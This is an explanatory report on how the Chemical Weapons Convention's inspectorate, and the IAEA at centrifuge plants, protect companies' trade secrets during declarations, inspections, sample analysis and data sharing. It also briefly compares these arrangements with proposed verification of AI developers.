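# Protecting confidential business information held by international inspectorates

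## What international inspectors learn about companies, and who must protect it

International inspectorates are the staff of international organisations who check on site that countries are obeying a treaty. Some treaties cover private industry, and their inspectors spend much of their time on company premises. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), for example, inspects about 200 industrial facilities a year. Inspectors have to see production figures, equipment and paperwork that companies normally keep from competitors. Much of this is confidential business information, meaning trade secrets and other non-public commercial or technical data whose disclosure would harm the company that owns it.

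### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997. The treaty bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires countries to destroy any they have. It has 193 members, called States Parties. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, lists the four countries that were outside the treaty in September 2025. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed.

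Member states take decisions in an annual Conference and a smaller Executive Council. The permanent staff, including inspectors, form the Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. China Daily reported that the Conference had appointed the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior to succeed Fernando Arias of Spain as Director-General for four years from 25 July 2026. Each State Party also has a National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW on behalf of the country and its companies. Britain's is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

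The OPCW inspects factories because many chemicals used to make chemical weapons also go into pesticides, medicines, plastics, inks and paints. Industry now accounts for most of its inspections, with 200 out of 229 in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in July 2023.

The treaty sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much civilian use they have. A further category covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk, because their equipment could also make toxic ones. The table lists the number of facilities open to inspection at the end of 2024 alongside the inspections of 2025, which Arias reported in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

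| Category | What it covers | Facilities open to inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve and blister agents and similar chemicals, with little or no peaceful use | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals usable for weapons, with some legitimate uses but no large-scale production | 229 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals usable for weapons that industry makes in large quantities | 374 | 10 |
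| Other chemical production facilities | Plants making unlisted organic chemicals, generally above 200 tonnes a year | 4,441 | 130 |
| Total | | 5,072 | 200 |

### What one plant reports

A factory in Britain might make 40 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a solvent for ballpoint-pen ink, and its owners might have no connection with weapons. But thiodiglycol is also a precursor of mustard gas, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lists it in part B of Schedule 2. In a 1997 advisory for American industry, reproduced in FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro gave ballpoint-pen manufacturers as an example of the "unlikely" businesses that the treaty would reach.

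UK government guidance (2025) requires a plant to make a declaration if it produces, processes or consumes more than 1 tonne of a part B chemical a year. The threshold for inspection is 10 tonnes. The ink-solvent factory, at 40 tonnes, must therefore make a declaration and may be inspected.

A declaration is the report that a State Party sends to the OPCW about relevant chemicals and plants on its territory. India's National Authority (NACWC) publishes a set of the forms. One form in the *Declarations Handbook 2013* has fields for the name of the plant site, the company that owns or operates it, the street address and the precise coordinates. The list in NACWC's *Declaration Forms and Activity Codes* includes further forms for the plant's activities, its production capacity for each declared chemical, and the activities it anticipates. The solvent factory therefore has to report its plans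 for the next year every autumn and its activities for the past year every spring, and both reports would interest a rival.

The factory enters this data in the British National Authority's secure online database. The National Authority combines it with other companies' data and passes the national declaration to the OPCW in The Hague through an encrypted exchange system, as the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes. Officials at both the National Authority and the OPCW therefore hold the company's figures before any inspector visits.

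Countries also report national totals. Under the Schedule 2 rule reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, each country reports the quantities of each chemical it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, with the trade figures broken down by partner country. Where a country has only one producer of a chemical, the national production figure is that company's figure. This is a real possibility in small categories. Only nine British organisations submitted Schedule 2 declarations in 2025, and they may work with quite different chemicals.

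### What a visit adds

The declaration forms do not cover how a chemical company makes its products, which is usually the information it guards most closely. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the UK National Authority's guide for companies awaiting inspection, explains that inspectors therefore arrive with little or no knowledge of a site's manufacturing processes and learn about them during the inspection.

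The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice before inspecting a Schedule 2 site. It sends two to four inspectors, or up to six if they plan to take samples. They are full-time, technically qualified staff from countries that have ratified the Convention, and the British government has accepted each of them in advance. Two officials from the National Authority and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down normally accompany them throughout.

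The company opens with a briefing of up to three hours. The guide suggests covering:

- the history and physical layout of the site, with a map
- where the plant makes the declared chemical, and how much it makes each year
- any other scheduled chemicals on the site
- laboratories, waste treatment, workshops and warehouses
- any concerns about commercial confidentiality.

It also recommends handing over copies of the presentation and, where helpful, organisation charts and brochures. Inspectors then tour the site, physically inspect it and review the company's records. An inspection of a Schedule 2 site may last 96 hours, and writing the report may take up to 24 more.

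A chemical engineer could work out a good deal by walking through the ink-solvent factory. The size and order of the vessels point to the process design, and the temperatures, pressures and feed rates on a control-room screen come close to being the recipe. Inspectors must also make sure that nobody is diverting the solvent to a prohibited use, and the obvious way for the company to show this is with delivery records, which include customers' names. Laboratory analysis may add information about impurities and by-products, but inspectors seldom use it, and only six industrial inspections in 2024 involved sampling. The company can protect unrelated secrets through managed access, which means covering, removing or restricting sight of them while still letting inspectors check what they need.

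An inspection can also lead to further disclosure. The OPCW recorded no uncertainties about compliance in its 200 industrial inspections in 2024, but in 108 of them the inspectors recommended that the country supply more information in its declarations.

### How many companies this affects

By the end of August 2025 the Secretariat had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. It carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, before recovering to 200 in 2024. In 2025 it carried out 200 inspections in 39 countries. The OPCW plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though Arias warned the Executive Council in March that rising travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in several countries could prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

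Based on the table, a Schedule 2 site had roughly a one in five chance of being inspected in 2025, compared with about one in 34 for a plant in the "other" category. Most companies in the system therefore disclose far more through their yearly paperwork than through inspections, while a small group of Schedule 2 producers can expect a visit every few years.

Britain shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its National Authority deals with about 350 organisations a year. In 2025, one organisation declared past activities for Schedule 1 chemicals, nine for Schedule 2, none for Schedule 3 and 66 for unlisted organic chemicals, and 253 reported smaller quantities for the national totals. The OPCW carried out five inspections in Britain that year, all of which ended without unresolved issues. Three were at industrial sites producing organic chemicals, and one of those inspections included sampling.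 The other two were at government facilities at Porton Down.

### Why a leak is hard to repair

In intellectual property law, "trade secret" is a narrower category than confidential business information. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, protects undisclosed information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The ink-solvent factory's reaction conditions would probably qualify. Next year's production plan might or might not qualify, depending on the country, but a competitor could still use it to undercut the company on price.

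The middle condition explains why companies worry so much about inspections. A patent holder publishes an invention and in return can stop others from using it for a fixed period. A trade secret holder cannot stop others from using a method they found independently or worked out by taking the product apart. The owner's head start lasts only as long as competitors do not know the method.

Once competitors know a secret method, a court has limited ways to repair the harm. It can order the person who leaked the method to pay, and it can forbid a firm that took part in the leak to use it. But it cannot make engineers forget what they have read, and its orders may be unenforceable in the competitor's country. The owner also has to notice the leak, which is hard because a competitor that cuts its costs by copying a process looks, from outside, much like one that has improved its own.

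In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that a company had submitted to a federal regulator, the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. A company that admits inspectors therefore needs to know what duty of confidentiality they have and to whom they owe it.

### The company's position under the treaty

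They owe it to states, because the Convention is an agreement between countries and companies are not parties to it. Article VI, as quoted in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), places the duty to declare on "each State Party". The ink-solvent factory has to report and admit inspectors because a British statute, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, requires it to.

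The OPCW's secrecy rules are in the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex), which is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The annex gives the Director-General primary responsibility for protecting confidential information. Staff may not disclose it to unauthorised persons, even after they leave, and each signs a secrecy agreement covering their employment and the five years after it. Governments that receive information from the OPCW must handle it according to its level of confidentiality.

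Under the Annex, information is confidential if the State Party "from which the information was obtained and to which the information refers" designates it so. It is also confidential if the Director-General judges that its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that State Party or the machinery for carrying out the treaty. Neither test mentions damage to a company. The State Party also decides whether to consent to publication.

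A government can get the OPCW to keep information confidential. One country that declared chemical weapons asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected information, and the annual report for 2024 still lists it only as "a State Party", alongside Albania, India, Russia and others. The owner of the solvent factory cannot do this itself for its process data. The 1997 advisory told American companies to mark their documents as confidential and then ask the US government to request confidential treatment from the OPCW.

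Complaints also go through the government. If a State Party alleges a breach of confidentiality, the Director-General must promptly open an investigation. A letter from the factory does not by itself create this obligation. However, the Director-General must also act on finding sufficient indication of a violation, which a well-documented letter might provide. The Confidentiality Commission may consider disputes about breaches that involve both a State Party and the organisation. The Annex also states that the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff.

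The case for this arrangement is that a government has diplomatic weight that a mid-sized solvent maker lacks, and it usually wants its own industry to do well. But a government may prefer not to accuse an international body whose inspections it supports, or may think one company's loss too small to raise. The company then has no way under the treaty to pursue the matter itself.

AI companies may soon face the same problem. Researchers have proposed international agreements under which an outside body would check developers' computer chips and training runs. Some of the data these checks might involve is as valuable to its owner as a chemical recipe. If governments copied the Convention's design, an AI developer would report under national law and depend on its own government to complain if the data leaked.

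## Limiting what inspectors see and take away

Information is easiest to protect when inspectors never record it. Paragraph 8 of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex lets inspectors request only the information they need for their task and forbids them to record anything they learn by accident that is unrelated to compliance. Paragraphs 13 to 17 cover the visit itself and leave much of the work of protecting information to the government officials who accompany the team.

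### Arrangements made in advance

A Schedule 2 site such as the ink-solvent factory normally has a facility agreement, which sets out how inspections of that site will run. The Schedule 2 rules in the Convention's Annex on Implementation and Verification require one within 90 days of the first inspection, unless the government and the Secretariat agree that it is unnecessary. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility agreements* (2024) describes it as a site-specific agreement between the US government and the OPCW, so the company is not a party even though the agreement covers its buildings and files.

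The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 2 Plant Sites* (1998) is a form with 15 sections and 11 attachments for the two sides to fill in. The attachments that matter most for trade secrets cover:

- the areas that inspectors may enter
- the records that the site will routinely show them
- the points in the plant where staff will take samples
- the classification of documents that the site hands over
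- the removal of notes and data from the site, and copies of inspectors' notebooks for the host.

The form also has a space for arrangements to store confidential documents at the plant, if necessary in a "dual control container", which neither side can open alone. This follows from the Annex, which allows photographs, plans and other papers that inspectors need only for one site to be kept locked up there. A piping diagram of the solvent factory can stay in a sealed cabinet for the three or four years between visits, and the next team can check the plant against it without anyone in The Hague needing a copy.

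The notice of inspection names the site and every inspector on the team. A government can reject an inspector when the OPCW proposes them, or object later, with the objection taking effect after 30 days. But under the general rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, it cannot seek to remove anyone from a team after receiving notice of the inspection. A company that suspected an inspector of links to a competitor would have to tell its government well before any notice arrives.

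The inspectors carry a written mandate from the Director-General and may not go beyond it. In Britain, according to the UK National Authority, their equipment arrives in sealed bags. A government technical adviser checks it at the airport against the OPCW's list of approved items, and the government may exclude anything that does not match.

The company's main job in the remaining hours is to work out what its secrets are. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, written for American companies, officials will not treat information as confidential unless the company has identified it to them. The Bureau will send a team early to help if the company asks. An American company can also refuse consent, in which case officials seek a warrant. A British site that does not allow sufficient access can be prosecuted.

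### The briefing and the tour

Under paragraph 13, the host may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and the opening briefing is the natural time for this. Paragraph 14 requires inspectors to work in the least intrusive way that still lets them finish the job effectively and on time. They must also "take into consideration" any proposals the host makes, at any stage of the visit, for protecting secrets. They do not have to accept these proposals, so the two sides negotiate.

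What they negotiate is managed access. The fullest list of methods is in the rules for challenge inspections on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A challenge inspection is one that a country requests at short notice because it suspects another of cheating. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment
- log off computers and turn off instruments that show data
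- restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals
- ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings, or a share of the contents of one building, instead of seeing everything
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

British companies may use much the same methods in routine inspections. The American handbook adds planned routes that avoid sensitive areas, and "hide in place", which means leaving equipment where it is and not drawing attention to it. This last method looks like the weakest of them against a trained chemical engineer.

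Inspectors who see only a random selection of buildings can miss evidence. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and inspectors choose five. If the company were hiding something in one building, they would have a one in four chance of picking it. After three visits with a fresh choice each time, the chance rises to 58%. British Schedule 2 sites receive a visit every three or four years on average, so three visits would take about a decade, and the calculation assumes that the company never moves the evidence.

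Managed access works best for things the inspectors did not come to see. If the solvent factory also makes a patented resin in the next hall, it can cover that line and switch off its screens. The thiodiglycol line is harder to shield because it is the focus of the inspection. The areas that inspectors may examine there include feed pipes, valves, flow meters, control equipment and the "external aspect" of the reaction vessels. The list does not include the inside of a vessel, with any special stirrer or catalyst bed, but the flow meters and control panels show much of how the process runs.

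Smaller rules limit what inspectors can take away from the tour. Under the model agreement, the tour lasts no more than two hours. Inspectors may not operate the plant themselves and must ask staff to do it. Company staff or officials take any photographs, and each side keeps a copy. Inspectors may interview employees, but only with government representatives present, who can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the government in writing, and the report may note a refusal to answer.

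### The records

Inspectors then examine the company's records, which is probably the most revealing part of the visit for most companies. At a Schedule 2 site they check records for the last three calendar years and the current year to date. The British guide advises companies to have ready production records, sales invoices, import and export papers, stock figures, operating procedures and piping diagrams.

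The purpose is a mass balance, a calculation that accounts for every tonne. If the solvent factory began the year with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol, made 40, lost 1 as waste and ended with 4, it must have sold or used 40 tonnes, and its invoices and delivery notes should add up to that. If they add up to 38, the company has to explain the other 2 tonnes, enough to make about 2.6 tonnes of mustard gas.

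A company can redact much of this paperwork, such as prices, without affecting the sum. Customers' names are harder to redact, because inspectors also have to check that nobody diverted the chemical, and the sum comes out the same whether or not the customer exists. The facility agreement helps by fixing in advance which records the site will show and how inspectors will access them.

The rules let inspectors see and take away less at plants that handle less dangerous chemicals. The table compares the rules for Schedule 2 plants with those for Schedule 3 and other chemical plants, as set out in the OPCW's text of the Convention.

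| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility agreement | Normal, unless both sides agree to do without | Only if the government asks | Only if the government asks |
| Access to the declared plant | Focus of the inspection | Focus of the inspection | Focus of the inspection, but the government may apply managed access |
| Access to the rest of the site | To clear up ambiguities, under the facility agreement or managed access | To clear up ambiguities, as far as both sides agree | To clear up ambiguities, as far as both sides agree |
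| Records | Company provides them as appropriate | Only where both sides agree that they would help | Only where both sides agree that they would help |
| Sending samples to outside laboratories | If inspectors think it necessary | Only with the government's consent | Only with the government's consent |
| Longest inspection, unless extended | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Most inspections in 2025 were in the last column. At those plants, companies have a fair amount of legal freedom to keep their records closed, but doing so makes the inspection less convincing.

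### Samples and "blinded" analysis

Chemical analysis could expose more than any other step, because leftover ingredients and impurities in a sample can give clues to how the company made its product.

The usual instrument combines gas chromatography, which separates the mixture into its components, with mass spectrometry, which breaks up the molecules of each component and measures the masses of the pieces. The resulting pattern works rather like a fingerprint, and software compares it with a library of known patterns. With a large commercial library, an analyst could identify many of the ingredients in the solvent factory's reactor.

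In "blinded" mode, which the OPCW Laboratory also calls "restricted", the software compares the sample only with the OPCW's own database of chemicals relevant to the treaty, not with general libraries, and reports whether any of them are present. According to a fact sheet on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, US rules also limit analysts to looking for undeclared scheduled chemicals, unless the two sides agree otherwise after consulting the company.

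Other rules limit where the sample goes. Staff of the company or the government normally take it while inspectors watch, and analysis takes place on site where possible. The laboratory describes dividing each sample into eight portions. One goes to the host for reference, and the team uses two on site and keeps five in case outside laboratories have to repeat the analysis. If they do, at least two laboratories must analyse the sample, so more people handle the company's material when the result is in doubt.

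The OPCW tried out sampling at Schedule 2 plants between September 2006 and March 2008, during 13 inspections in 13 countries. It concluded that inspectors could carry out analysis effectively in both open and blinded mode, with samples in water or in solvents, and in laboratories away from the declared site (OPCW, 2008). The trial tested whether the method works in the field, but did not measure how much a chemist could have learned about each company's process from an open run.

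Blinded analysis can miss things, most obviously a chemical that is not in the database. The database held about 5,000 entries around 2014, and the laboratory warned that it might lack the chemical a plant was making. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not a schedule lists it. Novichok nerve agents, which attackers used in Salisbury in 2018, were not on the schedules until 2020, so a search limited to listed chemicals could have missed them before then.

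It can also produce false alarms. The laboratory regards process impurities and "false positives" as the biggest challenge in this work, because a wrong match would mean accusing a country of breaking the treaty. A harmless by-product may resemble a listed chemical closely enough for the software to report a match. In open mode, an analyst could look the pattern up in a general library and perhaps find the compound that fits better. Strict blinded mode prevents this check, so the company may have to disclose more to clear itself.

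American officials saw this problem early. A diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* records that they asked the Secretariat what would happen after an anomalous result, how much of the burden would fall on the company, and whether inspectors could use a larger database in blinded mode. They also asked whether the general rule on sampling was enough reason to request a sample, and the Secretariat said it was.

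In a later note, the OPCW proposed a compromise. If the inspected country agrees, the team may consult a commercial library, but only for compounds that have already matched something in the OPCW's database. The rest of the mixture stays unidentified. For an honest company this seems clearly better than the strict version, since it gives up information about one suspicious component and can clear its name more quickly. The compromise does not address chemicals missing from the database.

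### The report and the way out

Paragraph 17 of the Annex limits the inspection report to facts relevant to compliance. In Britain the company sees a draft before the inspectors leave, and officials and company staff can point out sensitive business information and suggest changes. The company also has to agree the report's classification, which determines how the OPCW will store and handle it. The inspectors give the host a list of the samples, documents and data they intend to take away.

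Officials then check the inspectors' equipment before it leaves, making sure that the computers' hard drives are blank and that no documents leave without the company's full consent. This check is an important safeguard for blinded analysis, because the instrument has to measure the whole mixture before the software can search it for listed chemicals. The company depends on the inspectors' secrecy agreements to protect what they remember.

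### Whether the restrictions help a violator

A company or government making chemical weapons could also use any of these measures to hide the work, for example by covering a reactor. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, called the tradeoff between checking compliance and protecting trade secrets unavoidable, but judged that companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance.

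The treaty leaves the burden of proof on the host. Paragraph 13 allows a country to take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect confidentiality, provided that it still demonstrates compliance. Under the more specific rules for challenge inspections, a host that covers something must make every reasonable effort to show that the covered item has no banned purpose, for example by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host may not use managed access to conceal a violation.

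A normal business has good reason to withhold very little in a routine inspection, because hiding too much can lead to a finding of "uncertainty". Inspectors can record one if missing records prevent a mass balance, or if they have not seen enough to rule out production of Schedule 1 chemicals. The British guide says such a finding suggests to every member state that the country is breaking the treaty. It also warns companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use will arouse suspicion and lead to more questions. A British company that caused the finding by withholding access could face prosecution.

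This works well against a company acting alone, since its own government wants a clean report, but less well if the government is the violator. The officials who negotiate what inspectors see would then be helping to hide the evidence, and would readily supply plausible paperwork. The absence of any uncertainties in 2024 most likely reflects an honest industry, but a well-run deception would produce the same result.

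Challenge inspections are meant for that situation, but no country has ever asked for one. Britain and other members have run practice inspections with the OPCW. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the workshop proceedings edited by Tucker (2002), has a chapter on lessons from the British trials.

Rehearsals can show whether hosts and inspectors manage to agree on access. Measuring how much confidential information leaks would require a different experiment, in which the inspectors wrote down everything they had worked out about the process and the company checked their answers. Without such results, confidence in managed access has to rest mostly on the judgement of people who have taken part in inspections.

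### Short, unannounced visits to centrifuge plants

Inspectors of uranium enrichment plants faced the same conflict more than a decade before the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they agreed to see less in exchange for being able to make surprise visits. A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins rapidly to separate the lighter form of uranium, which fuels reactors and bombs, from the heavier one. Plants connect large numbers of centrifuges in groups called cascades. The centrifuge design is a valuable trade secret, and it can also help a country make nuclear weapons. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where they helped to start its nuclear weapons programme.

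The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must carry out safeguards, the checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, without spreading the technology. An agreement published by the UK Government (2024) restates the IAEA's duty to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets". At a centrifuge plant, the cascade hall is the hard part. Inspectors can weigh and measure the uranium entering and leaving without going near a centrifuge, but an operator could change the pipework inside the hall to make highly enriched uranium, perhaps from undeclared material.

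Between 1980 and 1983 the countries with commercial centrifuge technology worked on this in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany took part, along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. They settled on "limited frequency unannounced access" for plants enriching uranium to no more than 5%, the usual range for reactor fuel.

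Inspectors regularly visit the areas outside the cascade halls to check uranium cylinders and the operator's accounts. They may also ask to enter the halls without warning, between four and 12 times a year at a plant with a capacity of up to 1,000 tonnes of separative work. (Separative work is the standard measure of enrichment effort, and 1,000 tonnes a year would supply roughly eight large reactors.) The operator must let them in within two hours. Inside, they follow an agreed route and look for pipework or equipment that does not match the declared layout. They can also take radiation measurements and apply seals. The operator may cover parts of the machinery that would reveal how the centrifuges work.

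The ink-solvent factory has at least 48 hours' warning before inspectors spend up to four days examining its equipment and files, while the centrifuge operator has two hours' warning of a short walk past machines whose workings stay hidden. Two hours is enough to put covers in place but hardly enough to dismantle illicit pipework, clean up and restore the declared layout. Restricting what inspectors see therefore hinders the IAEA less than it would if the operator had two days to prepare.

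This arrangement depends on inspectors being able to see a violation from outside the machine. It worked for enrichment because the signs of cheating, such as extra pipes, are separate from the secret design of the spinning parts. In many chemical plants the two overlap, because the temperatures and flows that show what a plant is making are also part of the recipe.

Later methods have relied even less on visual inspection. In the mid-1990s the IAEA began wiping surfaces in enrichment plants to collect dust, because a few particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. Like blinded chemical analysis, the test can give inspectors the result they need without revealing how the machines work. Safeguards researchers now use a reference plant of 4,000 tonnes a year with 80 cascades, four times the size for which the Hexapartite visit numbers were set. They propose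 adding instruments that continuously weigh the cylinders and measure enrichment through the pipes.

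## How inspection data is stored and passed to other governments

After a visit, the OPCW holds two sets of information about the solvent factory: the declarations that its government sends twice a year, and whatever the inspectors brought back. Other member states have a right to the declarations but much less access to the inspection material.

### The company's own government

A company's data goes to its own government first, and national law determines who else in the country can see it. Some data never reaches the U.S. government, because the U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals* exempts substances containing less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical from reporting and routine inspection. An American company would not have to report an ink containing 5% thiodiglycol, but it would have to report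 pure thiodiglycol above the usual thresholds.

A separate provision, 22 U.S.C. 6744, covers the information that companies do report. It bars federal agencies from releasing confidential business information under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request government records. Without this rule, a competitor could ask for an American solvent maker's declarations.

The statute still lets several groups have the information:

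- the OPCW's Technical Secretariat and other States Parties, as the Convention requires
- congressional committees with jurisdiction, if the chair or the senior minority member asks in writing
- other federal agencies, to enforce this or any other law
- participants in legal proceedings where it is relevant, with as much confidentiality as the proceedings allow.

Under the broadest exception, the government "shall disclose" any information that it determines is in the national interest to disclose. It must normally give the company 30 days' notice. If the company objects, the agency must hear its case, and the National Authority must announce the outcome at least 10 days before the planned disclosure. The company cannot veto the disclosure, and the government can skip the notice if national security or law enforcement requires it.

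These safeguards apply only to national-interest disclosures. The statute does not entitle a company to notice or a hearing before its data goes to The Hague, or from there to other governments.

Under the U.S. Code, an official who wilfully discloses protected information to an unauthorised person can go to prison for up to five years. The same rules apply to employees of the Technical Secretariat, although their immunity would block a prosecution unless the Director-General lifted it.

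### Delivery to The Hague

Governments traditionally sent declarations by diplomatic pouch, and some still deliver them by hand. According to an OPCW (2008) guide for National Authorities, an accredited representative makes an appointment, goes to a particular room at headquarters, shows an identity card to two members of staff and receives a signed receipt. Post, courier, fax and ordinary email do not meet the confidentiality rules. When the Secretariat has something for a government to collect, it sends a fax announcing that "a document" is ready, leaving out the title if that is also confidential.

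Since 2014 governments have also been able to use the Secure Information Exchange System (SIX), the encrypted channel through which Britain sends its declarations. Each government names up to four people, who encrypt files with their own keys. In April 2026, 69 states were registered, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). By then the Secretariat had received 72 declarations on past activities for 2025, 42 of them through SIX.

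Many of the confidentiality problems the OPCW reports arise at this stage. It told its 2023 review conference that it had recorded 40 confidentiality incidents since late 2018, almost all because governments broke the rules for delivering material.

### Who decides what is confidential

Under the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017), the state that supplies information decides how sensitive it is. If a state submits an unmarked declaration that appears confidential, the Director-General gives it a provisional classification and promptly consults that state. When the Secretariat writes a document, the author proposes a classification and the Director-General makes the final decision. A document compiled from several sources normally takes at least the highest classification among them.

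The Confidentiality Annex's test does not include damage to companies, but the Policy adds it. The Director-General must consider whether disclosure could harm a firm or give another an advantage, and weigh this against the needs of verification and the benefits of informing the public. Governments "could" consider the same factors when they mark their own data, but the Policy does not require them to.

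The Policy has three classes of confidential information.

| Class | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples from the Policy |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be prejudicial to the Convention, or to the interests of a state, company or person | Declarations, general reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| OPCW Protected | May cause substantial damage to any of them | Declarations, unpublished information about production processes, facility agreements, inspection reports |
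| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage to any of them, including damage to commercial secrecy | Declarations, samples and their analysis, process flow diagrams, process parameters, customer lists with quantities sold |

The Policy does not define "substantial" or "serious", and declarations appear in all three rows because each government chooses the class for its own declarations. Two countries could therefore mark similar plants' figures differently. The solvent factory's owners can cite the examples when they ask British officials for a higher class. Their operating temperatures and customer list are clear candidates for Highly Protected.

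Inspectors must treat any unmarked sensitive information they see as Highly Protected until the host government decides otherwise. A classification lasts indefinitely unless the government sets an end date, and the OPCW needs that government's written consent to lower or remove it. A declassified document still needs separate approval before it can be published.

### Who can read it inside the Secretariat

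A file's class determines how staff must handle it. Access depends on a "need to know", meaning that the person needs the information for a specific part of their job. Seniority alone does not give access. Each job description specifies what confidential information the post requires, and a supervisor must authorise access to Highly Protected material in writing, case by case.

The Policy also requires the Secretariat to record who has opened each confidential file, and when. Staff normally need a senior colleague's recorded consent to copy a Highly Protected document. Each copy is numbered, and staff must file or destroy spare copies. The Office of Confidentiality and Security supervises these procedures, and a separate internal oversight office audits them.

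The OPCW runs two main computer networks. One connects to the internet and holds official and lower-risk confidential information, while the other has no internet connection and holds higher-risk confidential information. The OPCW has also upgraded its monitoring to combine activity logs centrally, which makes unusual patterns of behaviour easier to notice.

Under paragraph 2(f) of the Annex, the Secretariat must store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant, as far as effective verification allows. The Policy does this with a coding system. A code would stop someone who opened the wrong file from learning which company it described. It would give weaker protection against a chemist who knew the industry, because a file about a British plant making 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year could apply to very few companies. Staff who plan inspections also need the plant's name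 and address.

### Thirty days' notice

The OPCW must notify a government at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities in that country. For inspectors, the notice proposing them for the job meets this requirement, and the government can reject them. For office staff, such as an analyst who checks declarations, the OPCW Annex requires the notice but does not mention a right to refuse.

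A government could still use the time to raise a concern informally. But the rules do not require it to pass the notice on to the companies whose data the new analyst will read. The solvent factory might be the only party that knows the analyst once worked for its main competitor.

### How long staff must keep silent

The staff's duty of confidentiality under paragraph 7 of the Annex has no end date, but the secrecy agreement each staff member signs under paragraph 9 expires five years after they leave. The OPCW (2015) has published the standard text of the agreement, which is based on paragraph 9 and a staff rule.

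The difference matters because a chemical process can stay secret for decades. Suppose an inspector studied the solvent factory's control panels in 2026 and left the OPCW in 2028. The agreement would expire in 2033. If the inspector took the process to a competitor in 2035, they would still be breaking paragraph 7, but the OPCW could no longer rely on the agreement. Individuals are not parties to the Convention, so any case would probably depend on national law about trade secrets or official information. The American statute might not help, because it expressly covers former US officials but refers to the Secretariat's staff only as "employees".

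Former OPCW employees whose agreements have expired are fairly common, because the OPCW limits how long people can work there. According to its report to the 2023 review conference, its tenure policy provides for staff turnover of 14% a year, and actual turnover had been significantly higher. At a steady 14%, just over half the staff would leave within five years.

The Annex could have avoided the problem by making the agreements permanent, at least for trade secrets. One argument for a time limit is that people need to work in their field again, and a chemist may find it hard to separate general expertise from what they learned at a particular plant. But five years is short for a process that a company may use for 20, and a limit tied to the type of information would fit the risk better.

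### What other governments receive

Paragraph 2(b) is probably the rule in the Annex that most affects companies' secrets. It requires the Secretariat to routinely give States Parties the data they need to be sure that other members are complying. This data expressly includes the initial and annual declarations.

A high classification does not stop the OPCW from passing a company's data to other governments. The OPCW Policy treats every member state as having an "unconditional" need to know, and says that a government cannot block the distribution of information that the Convention requires the OPCW to share. If Britain marked the solvent factory's declaration Highly Protected, other governments would have to handle the data more carefully, but the Secretariat could still send it to them without Britain's permission or giving the company an opportunity to object.

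The OPCW Secretariat sends out a batch of redacted declarations twice a year (*Update on the Secure Information Exchange System*, 2025). In 2025 it sent them to 35 States Parties through the Secure Information Exchange (SIX) system, and other states may have collected copies by hand. New terms introduced that year allowed the Secretariat to send a wider range of classified documents through SIX, up to Highly Protected, including documents about states that do not use the system themselves.

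The OPCW's updates on the system do not list what the Secretariat redacts. The Annex provides for processing inspection reports into less sensitive forms, where necessary, before they go to anyone other than the Secretariat and the inspected state. It does not provide for redacting declarations.

If the Secretariat removed only the factory's name and address, a foreign official would still see that a British plant makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol, and somebody in the ink trade could probably identify the plant. Removing the tonnage would protect the company better but leave other governments with little to check.

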